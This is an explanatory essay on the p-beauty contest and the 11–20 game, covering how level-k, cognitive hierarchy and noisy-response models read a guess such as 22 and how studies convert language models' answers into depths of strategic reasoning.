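# Observational equivalence of reasoning levels in language models' game choices

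## The guessing game and the accounts that one number can fit

The p-beauty contest is a guessing game that economists use to study how people reason about each other. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to p times the average of all the numbers wins. Everyone knows p in advance, and it is usually two-thirds. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 likened the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the prettiest faces from a page of photographs. The winner was the reader whose picks best matched the average taste of all the entrants, so a reader who wanted to win had to guess what other people would guess.

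Researchers now put the same question to large language models, and many treat the answer as a measure of how deeply the model reasons about others. Suppose a model answers 22. It may have reasoned two steps, expecting the others to start from the midpoint, 50, and answer two-thirds of it, about 33, which would make two-thirds of 33 the winning answer. It may have reasoned one step, aimed at 33 and missed, as a player with noisy choices sometimes will. It may have worked out the game's equilibrium, which is 0, but chosen a higher number because it judged that the other players would not get that far. Or it may have repeated an answer, or a method for finding one, from its training text.

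The difference matters to people who use such guesses to grade models. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, estimate each model's depth of reasoning from its answers to this game and two others. If a recalled 22 counts as two steps, the grade reflects what the model read. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, add that depth matters for safety because a deeper reasoner can exploit a shallower one, so anyone who lets models deal with people should want to know it. Other researchers use models as cheap stand-ins for human subjects. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that a faithful stand-in has to reproduce the mixture of reasoning depths behind human choices as well as the spread of those choices. A model that retrieves a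 level for a familiar type of game, instead of computing one from the game it is given, could look human on the standard version but not when the rules change.

### Rules and equilibrium

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) describes a game in which players simultaneously choose any number between 0 and 100, including fractions. The winner receives a fixed prize, players who tie split it, and the rest get nothing. Because the prize does not depend on the number chosen, a player who cares only about the money needs to consider only the chance of being closest.

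A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what they expect the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. When p is two-thirds, the game's only Nash equilibrium is for everybody to pick 0.

Nagel proves that the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which somebody chose a positive number, and let h be the highest number chosen. The average cannot exceed h, so two-thirds of the average is below h, and a player at h would have a better chance of winning with a slightly lower number. This is therefore not an equilibrium. When everyone chooses 0, nobody gains by switching. If one player out of ten switches from 0 to 10, the average rises to 1 and the target to 0.67, and the nine players who stayed at 0 are closer to it. The proof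 requires that players can always choose a slightly lower number. If they can choose only whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium in groups of four or more.

A player can also reach 0 by repeatedly ruling out numbers that are too high. Even if everybody picked 100, the target would be 66.7, so no number above 66.7 does better than 66.7. If all the players see this, nobody goes above 66.7 and the target cannot exceed 44.4. If they all see that as well, the ceiling drops to 29.6, then to 19.8, and so on towards 0. Each cut requires more confidence in the other players, first that they are rational, then that they believe the rest are rational, and so on.

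In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) split equilibrium into two requirements: players choose rationally given their beliefs, and those beliefs match what the others actually do. A player can meet the first without the second. Someone who expects an average of 33 chooses rationally by answering 22, whether or not they know where the equilibrium is.

With two players, the lower number always wins because it is closer to two-thirds of the average, so 0 can never lose. The reasoning about levels below applies to larger groups.

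### The ladder of levels

The level-k model assumes that players choose rationally given their beliefs, but not that those beliefs are correct. A level-0 player does not think about the other players. A level-1 player best responds to the belief that all others are level 0, and in general a level-k player best responds to the belief that all others are level k-1. The level-0 player's non-strategic choice is called the level-0 anchor. In the p-beauty contest it is usually 50, which Nagel interprets either as the average choice of players who pick at random from the whole range or as a number that stands out.

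If everyone else averages 50, two-thirds of the average is 33.3, and that is the level-1 guess. A level-2 player expects everyone to say 33.3 and answers 22.2. Each further level multiplies by two-thirds once more, so that

guess of level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

which gives 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9 for levels 0 to 4. The guesses shrink towards 0, but no finite level gets there. A level-10 player still says 0.9.

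This formula ignores the player's own guess, which is part of the average and pulls the target down slightly. In a group of eleven, the size Kader and Lee use in their standard prompt, a level-1 player who allowed for this and wanted to hit the target exactly would guess 32.3, and a level-2 player would guess 20.8.

The other complication is more awkward, because a player can win without hitting the target. If ten others all pick exactly 50, every whole number from 13 to 49 wins outright. If the player picks 22, for example, the average is 47.5 and the target is 31.6, so 22 misses by 9.6 while the others miss by 18.4. 22 is therefore already a best response for a level-1 player who expects ten identical 50s. Kader and Lee use a "best guess", two-thirds of the average that the player expects, instead of a best response. That seems reasonable, since opponents who scatter around 50 may land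 anywhere and a guess far from the target is risky. But the sharp steps of the ladder come from this convention as well as from the rules of the game.

### When the others are a mixture

A level-2 player holds the odd belief that everybody else reasons exactly one step. Camerer and colleagues replace this belief in their cognitive hierarchy model, in which each player believes the others are a mixture of all lower levels. They call the levels steps of thinking and assume that the number of steps in the population follows a Poisson distribution, so the share of players who take k steps is e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!, where the single parameter τ (tau) is the average number of steps. They suggest that a τ of 1.5 could serve for many games. A player who takes k steps knows the true proportions of players who take fewer steps, ignores everyone else, and rescales those proportions to add up to one.

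With τ = 1.5, zero-step players make up 22.3% of the population and one-step players 33.5%. A two-step player considers only these two groups, so their shares rescale to 40% and 60%. Zero-step players average 50 and one-step players choose 33.3, so the two-step player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and chooses two-thirds of that, 26.7. In the level-k model, a two-step player chooses 22.2.

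The same calculation, carried further down, gives these guesses:

| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (anchor) | 50 (on average) |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |

In the right-hand column the guesses level off near 22.3 because a player at the fifth step has already taken almost the whole population into account. An answer of 22 therefore implies two steps of reasoning under the level-k model but five or more under this version of the cognitive hierarchy. The two interpretations differ by at least three steps even if the player makes no mistakes and does not rely on recall.

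*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that includes both models as special cases. The player averages the guesses of all lower levels, weighted by how common the player believes each level to be, and multiplies the result by two-thirds. The weights can also be shifted towards the levels just below the player's own. The rule becomes the level-k model if all the weight is on the next level down, and the cognitive hierarchy model if the weights are not shifted at all. A two-step player at τ = 1.5 can therefore guess anything from 22.2 to 26.7, depending on an unobserved belief.

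### The 11–20 game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game to make the levels easier to identify. Two players each request a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that amount of money. A player who requests one less than the other player receives an additional 20.

The level-0 request is 20, the largest sum on offer. It is the obvious choice for a player who does not want to think about the opponent, but also the safe choice for one who has thought about the opponent and prefers not to gamble. The best response to 20 is 19, which pays 39, and the best response to 19 is 18, which pays 38. Each further level requests one less, down to 11 at level 9. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best response to it is 20, and a level-10 player makes the same request as a level-0 player.

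The same loop rules out an equilibrium in which both players make fixed requests. Whatever one player requests, the other does best by requesting one less or going back to 20, which gives the first player a reason to change. In equilibrium, each player chooses randomly among the requests from 15 to 20, with probabilities of 25, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5% in that order. Against an opponent who does this, each of the six requests has an expected payoff of exactly 20. For example, a request of 17 pays 17 plus a 15% chance of another 20.

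Arad and Rubinstein count it as a merit of their game that the choice at each level stays the same when beliefs are less than certain. With the mixture from the cognitive hierarchy example, a player expects a request of 20 with probability 40% and a request of 19 with probability 60%. Asking for 18 then pays 18 + 0.6 × 20 = 30 on average, and asking for 19 pays 19 + 0.4 × 20 = 27. The level-2 choice is still 18, and remains 18 as long as the player assigns 19 a probability above 52.5%. In the p-beauty contest, the same mixture changed the guess from 22.2 to 26.7.

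### Which level, and whether there was one

Econometrics has exact terms for the difficulty with 22. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, calls a quantity identified if the model and unlimited data of the same kind would determine it uniquely. Two accounts are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observable data. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, define this more formally as implying the same distribution for almost all possible observations. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between such accounts. Asking a model the same question ten thousand times shows precisely how often it says 22, but if two accounts predict the same frequency for every answer, the replies favour neither account.

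The first step in inferring a reasoning level is to find which level a choice fits. According to Zhang and Sarkar, an observer can work back from an action to a level only if the game's level-to-action map, the rule that assigns each level its predicted action, gives no two levels the same action. The p-beauty contest with p = 2/3 and real numbers meets this condition because every power of two-thirds is different. Ebrahimi and colleagues can therefore write that actions in the beauty contest "map cleanly into perceived depth of reasoning". With p = 1, the contest fails the condition completely because every level predicts 50. The 11–20 game meets it up to level 9 and fails at level 10.

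All of this depends on a model, as Lewbel stresses identification always does. Here the model assumes an anchor (the unthinking choice), a player who believes everyone else reasons exactly one level below them, and error-free arithmetic. A player whose anchor is 33 needs only one step to reach 22.

A perfect level-to-action map gives the level of a player already known to be a level-k player, but it cannot show whether the player reasoned in levels at all. Arad and Rubinstein acknowledge that in their own game every request from 11 to 20 is by definition the choice of some level, so a person who picks 18 at random is classified as level 2. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, note that in simple games low-level players often make the same decisions as equilibrium players although they think differently. Collins, in *Level-k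 thinking*, a textbook chapter on the p-beauty contest, warns that even where data and theory appear to match, it is hard to know whether the players think as the theory describes.

The noisy one-step player and the exact two-step player both reason in levels, so those two accounts of 22 disagree about which level. The player who knows the equilibrium but doubts that the others will play it has a belief about the crowd, but need not have reasoned in levels to form it. A model that recalls 22 needs no belief about other players, yet the level-k formula still puts it at level 2.

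## Reading the guess as a depth of reasoning

The most direct account of a guess of 22 is that the player starts from 50, expects the others to answer 33, goes one step further and stops. The best argument for this account is that when enough people play the game, their guesses cluster near the numbers this step-by-step reasoning predicts, and the clusters move when p changes.

### Peaks at 33 and 22

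Nagel ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 people in each, seated far apart in a classroom. She set p at 2/3 in four sessions, 1/2 in three and 4/3 in three, and each person took part in only one session. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of each round earned 20 German marks, about $13 at the time. The first round matters most here because nobody had yet seen anyone else's choices.

With p at 2/3, the average guess in that round was 36.73. Nobody chose the equilibrium number, 0. Purely random guessing was also a poor prediction, since it would have put the average near 50.

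Nagel did not expect people to write 22.2 on a card, so she drew an interval around each predicted guess. The interval for level k runs from 50 × p^(k+1/4) to 50 × p^(k−1/4), a quarter of a step either way, with the ends rounded to whole numbers and the top one cut off at 50. For p = 2/3 this gives:

| Level | Predicted guess | Nagel's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45–50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 30–37 |
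| 2 | 22.2 | 20–25 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 13–16 |

The numbers in the gaps, such as 26 to 29, belong to no level. Almost half of the guesses fell in the intervals for levels 1 and 2, and few fell in the gap between them. At most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. Nagel also tested whether the guesses between levels 0 and 3 fell inside the intervals more often than random guesses would. They did for every value of p, at the 5% significance level or better.

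The guesses also moved with the multiplier p. The average fell to 27.05 when p was 1/2 and rose to 60.12 when p was 4/3. The median in the 4/3 sessions was 66, within a point of the level-1 guess of 66.7. These shifts are harder to attribute to private reasons than the peaks are, because somebody who picks 33 for a private reason, such as a lucky number, would presumably pick it whatever the multiplier.

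A few classrooms of students are a narrow sample for a claim about how people think. In 1997 economists ran the game with newspaper and magazine readers. Richard Thaler ran it in the *Financial Times*, Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Nagel in the Spanish business daily *Expansión*, and Reinhard Selten and Nagel in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, the German edition of *Scientific American*. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) analysed all three contests together in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, a working paper that became the journal article by Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues (2002).

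About 7,900 people entered. They had a week or two to think, and the prizes were large for an experiment. The *Financial Times* offered two return tickets to New York or Chicago. The averages were 18.91 in the *Financial Times*, 22.08 in *Spektrum* and 25.47 in *Expansión*, all well below the students' average. In each contest the most popular numbers were around 33, around 22 and at the equilibrium. Many readers also explained their choices, and Nagel and colleagues found nobody in these comments who had stopped at exactly four steps.

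These experiments were loosely controlled. Some readers colluded, a few sent in several numbers, and the rules in the *Financial Times* included an example in which 20 won, which Nagel and colleagues suspect pushed guesses down. Still, the same peaks appeared in three countries, under three sets of rules, among people with time to think and a real prize. Depth of reasoning explains the position of the peaks with one starting number and one multiplication, which is simpler than any rival account of human guesses.

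The average alone would not have supported this interpretation. *Spektrum*'s readers averaged almost exactly the level-2 guess of 22, but that average combined guesses near 33, near 22, at 0 and at various other numbers. A group can therefore average 22 without containing many level-2 players.

### Turning answers into levels

Researchers simulate a crowd with a single language model by asking it the same question many times. They then need a rule for converting the answers into levels of reasoning.

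The quick rule is to find the k for which 50 × p^k comes closest to the guess. Without rounding, the formula is

k = ln(guess / 50) / ln(p)

which gives 2.02 for a guess of 22 when p is 2/3. A guess of 30 comes out at 1.26, so it rounds to level 1. The formula returns some level for every number above 0, whatever the reason for choosing it. A player who writes 41 because that is her age gets 0.49, and anybody who guesses above 50 gets a negative level.

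Kader and Lee use a more careful method, which treats the answers as coming from a mixture of level-0 to level-4 players and players who choose the equilibrium. A level-0 player picks each whole number from 0 to 100 with probability 1/101. Every other type picks its predicted guess plus a random error that averages zero. Given the shares of the types and the size of the error, these assumptions determine the probability of each number, and therefore of the whole set of answers. The maximum likelihood estimate is the combination of shares and error size that makes the observed answers most probable.

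This handles stray answers better than the quick rule does. An 80 is far from every predicted guess, so it counts towards the random type. But the classification depends heavily on the size of the error, because a level-1 player with a large error could easily guess 22.

Kader and Lee fit the cognitive hierarchy model in much the same way, except that a single parameter τ, the average number of steps, determines both the guesses and the share of each type, whereas the level-k version lets the shares vary separately. When τ is 0, everybody chooses at random, and as τ grows, the players approach the equilibrium.

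In both versions the estimate describes a set of answers. A mixture of types is easy to interpret for people, since one student may reason one step and another two. It is less clear what a 30% share at level 1 means when all hundred answers come from one language model. It might mean that the model's depth of reasoning varies between conversations, or only that its answers vary.

### Six models under changed rules

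Kader and Lee tested three standard models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They also tested three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering: OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with its thinking mode on, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They prompted each model 100 times, in separate conversations, to act as a human decision maker in a game with ten other humans.

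Before collecting the answers, Kader and Lee checked that the models understood the game, asking each question 25 times. All six models got the rules right and could name a winning number when the question listed the other players' numbers. This supports reading the guess as a depth of reasoning. If a model can find a winning reply to numbers it has been given, a high guess in the game itself probably reflects what it expects the others to choose rather than a failure to understand the target.

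They then changed one rule at a time, setting p to 1/2 or 4/3, cutting the group to two players, leaving its size unstated, or replacing the average with the median. The table gives their estimates of τ, with human players in the last row.

| Player | Standard game (p = 2/3, 11 players) | p = 1/2 | p = 4/3 | Two players | Size unstated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
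| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 2.22 | 2.46 |
| Humans | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 3.01 | 2.46 |

In the standard game, the estimates rank the models roughly as one would expect, with o1-preview highest, Claude Sonnet 4 next and Gemini 1.5 Flash last. The level-k fit also puts o1-preview and Claude Sonnet 4 at the top. Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models have a capacity for strategic reasoning that standard models largely lack, and attribute it to training on step-by-step problem solving.

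But a capacity should change little when the rules change slightly. With p at 1/2 instead of 2/3, the game requires the same reasoning and easier arithmetic, yet all six estimates fall, and GPT-4's drops from 2.39 to 0.56. All six also fall when the prompt leaves out the group size. This hardly changes the game, because the prompt still explains the rules with an example of eleven players. Two of the estimates fall only slightly, but GPT-4's falls by a step and a half and Claude Sonnet 4's by nearly two.

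The median condition has a milder effect. τ is the same as in the standard game for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, but it falls by more than half for GPT-4 and to zero for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

With two players, o1-preview's τ jumps to 7.09 and the other five models' values fall. A τ of 7.09 means that the answers were almost all at or near 0. It cannot mean that Kader and Lee observed seven steps, since their fit has only four finite steps above level 0. A model can choose 0 directly by working out that the lower of two numbers always wins, without reasoning through successive levels. The highest depth in the table may therefore come from the game that requires the least reasoning about the other player.

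The most striking result is at p = 4/3, where five of the six models drop to 0.00 and o1-preview drops to 0.95. Here each further step of reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 66.7, then 88.9, and finally the maximum of 100. Kader and Lee suggest that the models learned mostly from texts about games in which each step lowers the guess, because the research literature concentrates on those games, and that the models cannot easily reverse the process.

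That may be right, but people do badly here as well. The estimate for Nagel's students at p = 4/3 is only 0.36, and Kader and Lee mention an earlier experiment by Ho, Camerer and Weigelt with p = 1.3, in which the human estimate was 0. Texts about other versions of the game are unlikely to explain these human results. The models can also multiply upwards well enough once they have an average to work from. Kader and Lee had groups of eleven copies of the same model play ten rounds, with the average and the target announced after each round. At p = 4/3 every model began at level 0 and then raised its guesses. By the tenth round all but Gemini 1.5 Flash had reached the equilibrium at 100.

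If the training explanation is correct, guesses in the standard game are also weaker evidence of depth of reasoning. A model that goes two steps down because its training texts contain that pattern has not worked out the two steps from the rules it was given.

### A zero for people who were not guessing at random

The human row casts doubt on the estimates. In the standard game it shows a τ of 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to 1.09. Almost half of Nagel's students were in the intervals for levels 1 and 2, and the guesses shifted with p as the ladder predicts, although a τ of 0 implies that the students chose at random. The estimate is also far below Camerer and colleagues' typical value of 1.5.

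Kader and Lee give a likely reason in their discussion of the 11–20 game. A one-parameter cognitive hierarchy model fits answers with several peaks poorly, so its best fit can be a low τ even when many answers are at higher steps. Nagel's data have separate peaks with wide scatter around them, so the same may well have happened there.

At the other extreme, the human τ for a group of unstated size is 3.01, with a narrow interval (2.91 to 3.12). Kader and Lee took human data from the newspaper contests, and one sample size they give, 1,468, matches the number of *Financial Times* entries that Nagel and colleagues plotted. So the 3.01 probably describes readers of a financial newspaper who had 13 days to think and had seen an example in which 20 won. If so, part of the difference between 0.00 and 3.01 reflects who was playing, and part reflects how unstable the estimate is. Separating the two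 would require fitting the same people in both conditions.

The comparison between models and humans has the same problem. o1-preview leads the human sample by 4.42 steps in the standard game but by only 0.42 when the group size is unstated, and most of that drop comes from a change in the human result.

Some of the models' intervals are very wide. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the standard game, the estimate is 4.00 and the interval runs from 0.00 to 4.23. For o1-preview in the median condition, the interval runs from 0.00 to 4.86. Kader and Lee obtained these intervals by repeatedly resampling the answers and redoing the fit, so such a wide interval probably means that the fit switches between two very different solutions when a few answers change.

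The τ estimates can reverse a ranking. At p = 4/3, τ is 0.00 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.36 for the students. But when Kader and Lee compared the raw answers, using a test on the full distributions, Claude Sonnet 4's were closer to the equilibrium than the students'. By the level-k fit, all three reasoning models also gave some non-random answers at p = 4/3, though τ is zero for two of those models.

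In the standard game, o1-preview chose lower numbers than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but this does not necessarily mean that it reasoned three and a half steps deeper.

### Older models and a lower count

Siting Estee Lu's *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, in Economics and Business Review (2025), reports a much lower average depth, between level 0 and level 1. Lu used data from an earlier study by Guo and colleagues, in which nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM and Llama 2, played 150 one-shot games against each other. One model, ChatGLM2, gave no usable answers. Each game allowed answers from 0 to a random upper limit of up to 1,000, and Lu rescaled them to 0 to 100.

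PaLM mostly chose 50, the midpoint. GPT-3.5 mostly chose about 33, which is level 1. Llama 2 scattered its answers widely. GPT-4 most often chose about 44, and Lu was surprised that its average level was slightly below that of GPT-3.5, the weaker model.

GPT-4 also appears in Kader and Lee's table, with a τ of 2.39. The two figures are not on the same scale, because τ is a fitted parameter, while Guo and colleagues' figure is an average of levels, each converted from a single guess. The prompts also differed. Guo and colleagues asked for a clever and rational player and gave no worked example, while Kader and Lee asked for a human player and gave two examples. GPT-4's τ fell to 0.83 when Kader and Lee left out only the group size, so a large gap between two studies with different prompts is not surprising.

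All of Lu's models date from 2023 or earlier. Kader and Lee's range from GPT-4, released in 2023, to a May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4. Neither set of results is a good guide to the models people were using in late 2026.

### Counting from an assumed start

The main objection to reading a guess as a depth of reasoning is that a level counts steps from a starting point the researcher chooses. In Lu's results, the models' average levels lie between 0 and 1 when counted from the midpoint of the range, but between 1 and 2.5 when the same answers are counted from the top. Lu uses the midpoint to keep the results comparable with earlier work, but concedes that the choice is open to dispute. The prompt gave the upper limit, whereas a model had to calculate the midpoint.

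GPT-4's answer of 44 is about 0.3 of a step of reasoning from a starting point of 50, but two steps from 100, since 100 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 44.4. Lu notes that 44 also fits two rounds of ruling out numbers that are too high, a process that starts from 100. GPT-3.5's answer of 33 fits one step from 50. If GPT-4 started from 100 and GPT-3.5 from 50, then GPT-4 reasoned further and the surprising ranking disappears, but the answers don't show where either model started.

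The same arithmetic applies to 22:

| Anchor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | **22.2** | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 33.3 | **22.2** | 14.8 |
| 57.6 | 38.4 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| 75 | 50 | 33.3 | **22.2** |

The players who start at 33 and 75 have not made a mistake, and they have reasoned no less carefully than the player who starts at 50.

Nagel saw the difficulty and designed part of her experiment around it. With p = 1/2, a ladder from 100 passes through 50, 25 and 12.5, and a ladder from 50 passes through 25 and 12.5, so the two share almost all of their steps. With p = 2/3, their steps differ. With p = 4/3, every step from 100 ends at 100 again, so a start at 100 cannot explain a concentration of guesses around 66. This is decent evidence that her students did not usually start from 100.

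After the first round, players knew the previous average, so she counted their steps from that number instead of 50. When p was below 1, guesses kept falling over the four rounds, but the most common depth stayed at two steps. A guess of 22 in the second round, after an average of 36.73 in the first, is only about 1.3 steps deep.

### Finding out where people start

In 2014, Burchardi and Penczynski devised a way to identify the anchor directly. They matched people anonymously into teams of two that split their earnings. Each person sent their partner a suggested number and a message arguing for it. Then both submitted a final number, and a computer picked one of the two at random as the team's choice. The message was the only way to influence the partner, so people had a reason to explain their thinking. They also wrote it before seeing their partner's message, so it contains their own reasoning.

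Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, repeated the experiment with 72 people at the University of Virginia. Two research assistants read each message without seeing the suggested number. They noted the lowest level compatible with the message and any belief about unthinking players that the reasoning started from. They then looked at the number and recorded the highest level compatible with both the message and the number.

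Burchardi and Penczynski found such an anchor for 36 people. The anchors averaged 55.28, and 21 of them were exactly 50. Wang and colleagues found one for 35 of their 72 subjects, with an average of 57.57, and only 13 of the 35 started from exactly 50. Both averages are significantly above 50. Burchardi and Penczynski hypothesize that the fraction two-thirds stands out in the rules and raises people's idea of a naive guess.

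With an anchor of 57.6, the level-1 guess becomes 38.4 and the level-2 guess becomes 25.6. When rounded, both numbers fall in the gaps between Nagel's intervals, where her method assigns no level. A guess of 22 is still closer to level 2 than to level 3, so the usual level-2 label still applies to the average person.

For an individual, however, the level implied by a guess depends on the person's anchor. Anchors in the new sample had a standard deviation of 21.3, so an anchor of 36 or 79 was not unusual. A guess of 22 is closest to level 1 for someone who starts at 36, because two-thirds of 36 is 24. For someone who starts at 79, it is closest to level 3, which predicts 23.4.

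The average also hides that 50 remains the most natural single choice. The median anchor in the new sample was 50, and the peaks in Nagel's data and in the newspapers are at 33 and 22, not at 38 and 26. The Virginia subjects were also much like Nagel's, with an average suggested number of 36.56 compared with 36.73 in her data. Most likely, a large group of people start from 50 and produce the peaks, while the rest start from points across the range and produce much of the scatter.

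Wang and colleagues could also compare these beliefs with what unthinking players actually did. They classed 11 of the 72 as clearly level 0, and those 11 suggested 49.82 on average. With so few people the comparison is rough, but they found no significant difference between this group's numbers and the anchors that the others had in mind, as Burchardi and Penczynski had also found. (In a variant of the 11–20 game, the same subjects' beliefs about level-0 players did not match what those players did.)

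For people, then, the standard anchor has support as a description of a group. It gives much less support for assigning a level to one person, even one who has explained her reasoning. Using both the message and the number, the assistants could assign a single level to only 28 of the 72 subjects. Another 16 could have been at level 1 or level 2.

### An anchor for a language model

This evidence comes from students, and a language model giving similar answers is not enough to show that it applies to the model. Kader and Lee assume that their models start from the usual 50 and count levels of reasoning from there, without measuring the actual starting point.

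Lu comes closer to a measurement. In later simulations with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, Lu asked each model for its own number, a brief reason, and the number that the other players were most likely to choose. In the first round, both models based their choice on a number they took to be popular, often the midpoint. That fits the usual anchor, but the evidence covers only two old models, and the popular number may not always have been the midpoint. Lu also asked about the actual opponents, whom a level-2 player would expect to choose 33. An observer who took that 33 for the anchor would count one step too few.

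Peaks in the distribution of guesses can hint at where the reasoning starts, as they do for people. In Lu's data, GPT-3.5's peak at 33 suggests a start at the midpoint of the range, but GPT-4's peak at 44 suggests a start at the top.

The prompt may supply other starting points. Kader and Lee explain the standard game with two examples. A guess of 14 wins in the first, where one of the losing guesses is 22, and a guess of 40 wins in the second. Nagel and colleagues worried that a single mention of 20 in the *Financial Times* rules had influenced readers, and there is no obvious reason why a language model would be less sensitive to such numbers. If a model took 40 as an ordinary guess and went down one step, it would answer about 27, and the standard count would place it between level 1 and level 2.

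## Reading the guess as a noisy response

Counting levels means assuming that the player was aiming for 22, which may be wrong. A person who reasons one step can misjudge the crowd or make an arithmetic mistake, and a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. On this account, a guess is one draw from the guesses the player might have made, so one near 22 may come from a level-1 player.

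People's choices do vary in this way. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018), in *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*, had students in Zurich play three versions of that game three times each, without seeing results in between. Students made the same choice all three times in only 26.9% of cases, and made three different choices in 25.5%. The payment rule changed a little from round to round, which may explain some of the switching, but the available numbers and the bonus stayed the same.

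### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Quantal response is a choice rule under which better-paying actions are more likely but mistakes occur, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. McKelvey and Palfrey brought it into game theory in 1995. The most common version is the logit rule:

probability of action a = e^(λ × π(a)) / (sum of e^(λ × π(b)) over all actions b)

Here π(a) is the payoff the player expects from action a, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0, the player picks every action with the same probability. As λ grows, the player chooses the best response more often, and at infinite λ always chooses it. The size of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, since multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten.

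For a level-1 player in the 11–20 game, who expects the opponent to request 20, the logit rule gives these probabilities:

| Request | Expected payoff | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| 19 | 39 | 10% | 53.8% | 91.9% |
| 18 | 18 | 10% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 11 | 11 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

At λ = 0.1 this player requests 18, the level-2 choice, about one time in fifteen without taking a second step of reasoning.

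In the p-beauty contest the payoff is the chance of winning, so how much a mistake lowers the payoff depends on how the player expects the others' guesses to be spread. Against ten guesses of exactly 50, both 22 and 33 win, so the logit rule makes them equally likely at every level of precision. If the player instead expects the guesses to scatter around 50, 22 and 33 no longer have the same chance of winning.

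### How much noise to assume

Kader and Lee use a simpler error, a random miss that averages zero and does not depend on payoffs. If the misses are normally distributed, the only unknown is their standard deviation, and a researcher can calculate how likely a guess of 22 is to come from a level-2 player.

Suppose that all players are level 1 or level 2, and that level-1 players are twice as common. The guess is 0.2 away from the level-2 target of 22.2 and 11.3 away from the level-1 target of 33.3. For a miss of size d and a standard deviation of s, the height of the normal curve is proportional to e^(−d²/2s²). Dividing the level-2 height by the level-1 height shows how strongly the guess favours level 2. Halving this ratio, because level-1 players are twice as common, gives the odds of level 2 against level 1.

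| | s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative height at 22, level 2 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Relative height at 22, level 1 | 0.077 | 0.526 |
| Ratio, level 2 to level 1 | 13.0 | 1.90 |
| Odds for level 2 after halving | 6.5 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |
| Probability of level 2 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the player is very probably at level 2. Level 1 becomes more likely once the standard deviation exceeds about 9.6, though only slightly so at 10. As the noise increases further, the probability of level 2 falls towards one third, the prior share of level-2 players.

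A single guess has no spread, so a researcher cannot use it to estimate the standard deviation of the noise. A crowd's guesses do allow an estimate, but they also differ because people start from different anchors. The anchors that Wang and colleagues elicited had a standard deviation of 21.3. Level-1 players who started from those anchors and made no mistakes would produce guesses with a standard deviation of 14.2, and fitting the model with everyone starting at 50 would misclassify all of that spread as noise.

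### Players who expect noise in others

If people make mistakes, a thoughtful player should expect those mistakes. The usual way of adding noise to the level-k model leaves this out. A level-2 player may miss the target, but the model still sets that target as if everybody else guesses exactly 33.

In quantal response equilibrium, players choose noisily and also expect others to do so, and their beliefs about the others' choices are correct on average. This is a strong assumption for people playing a game for the first time. In 2004 Goeree and Holt proposed noisy introspection, in which players still expect noise but their beliefs need not be correct. A player thinks about what the other will do, what the other thinks the player will do, and so on, with an error at each step. The errors grow with each step, as they do for a chess player looking many moves ahead, until the most distant step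 is a pure guess.

The 2018 version divides players into levels: level 0 chooses at random, level 1 makes a noisy best response to random play, and level 2 makes a noisy best response to level 1's noisy play. With no noise this is the level-k model, and with infinitely many levels it becomes quantal response equilibrium, provided the reasoning converges. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) makes a similar connection using two parameters, one for errors and one for how quickly a player's capacity to reason declines with each step.

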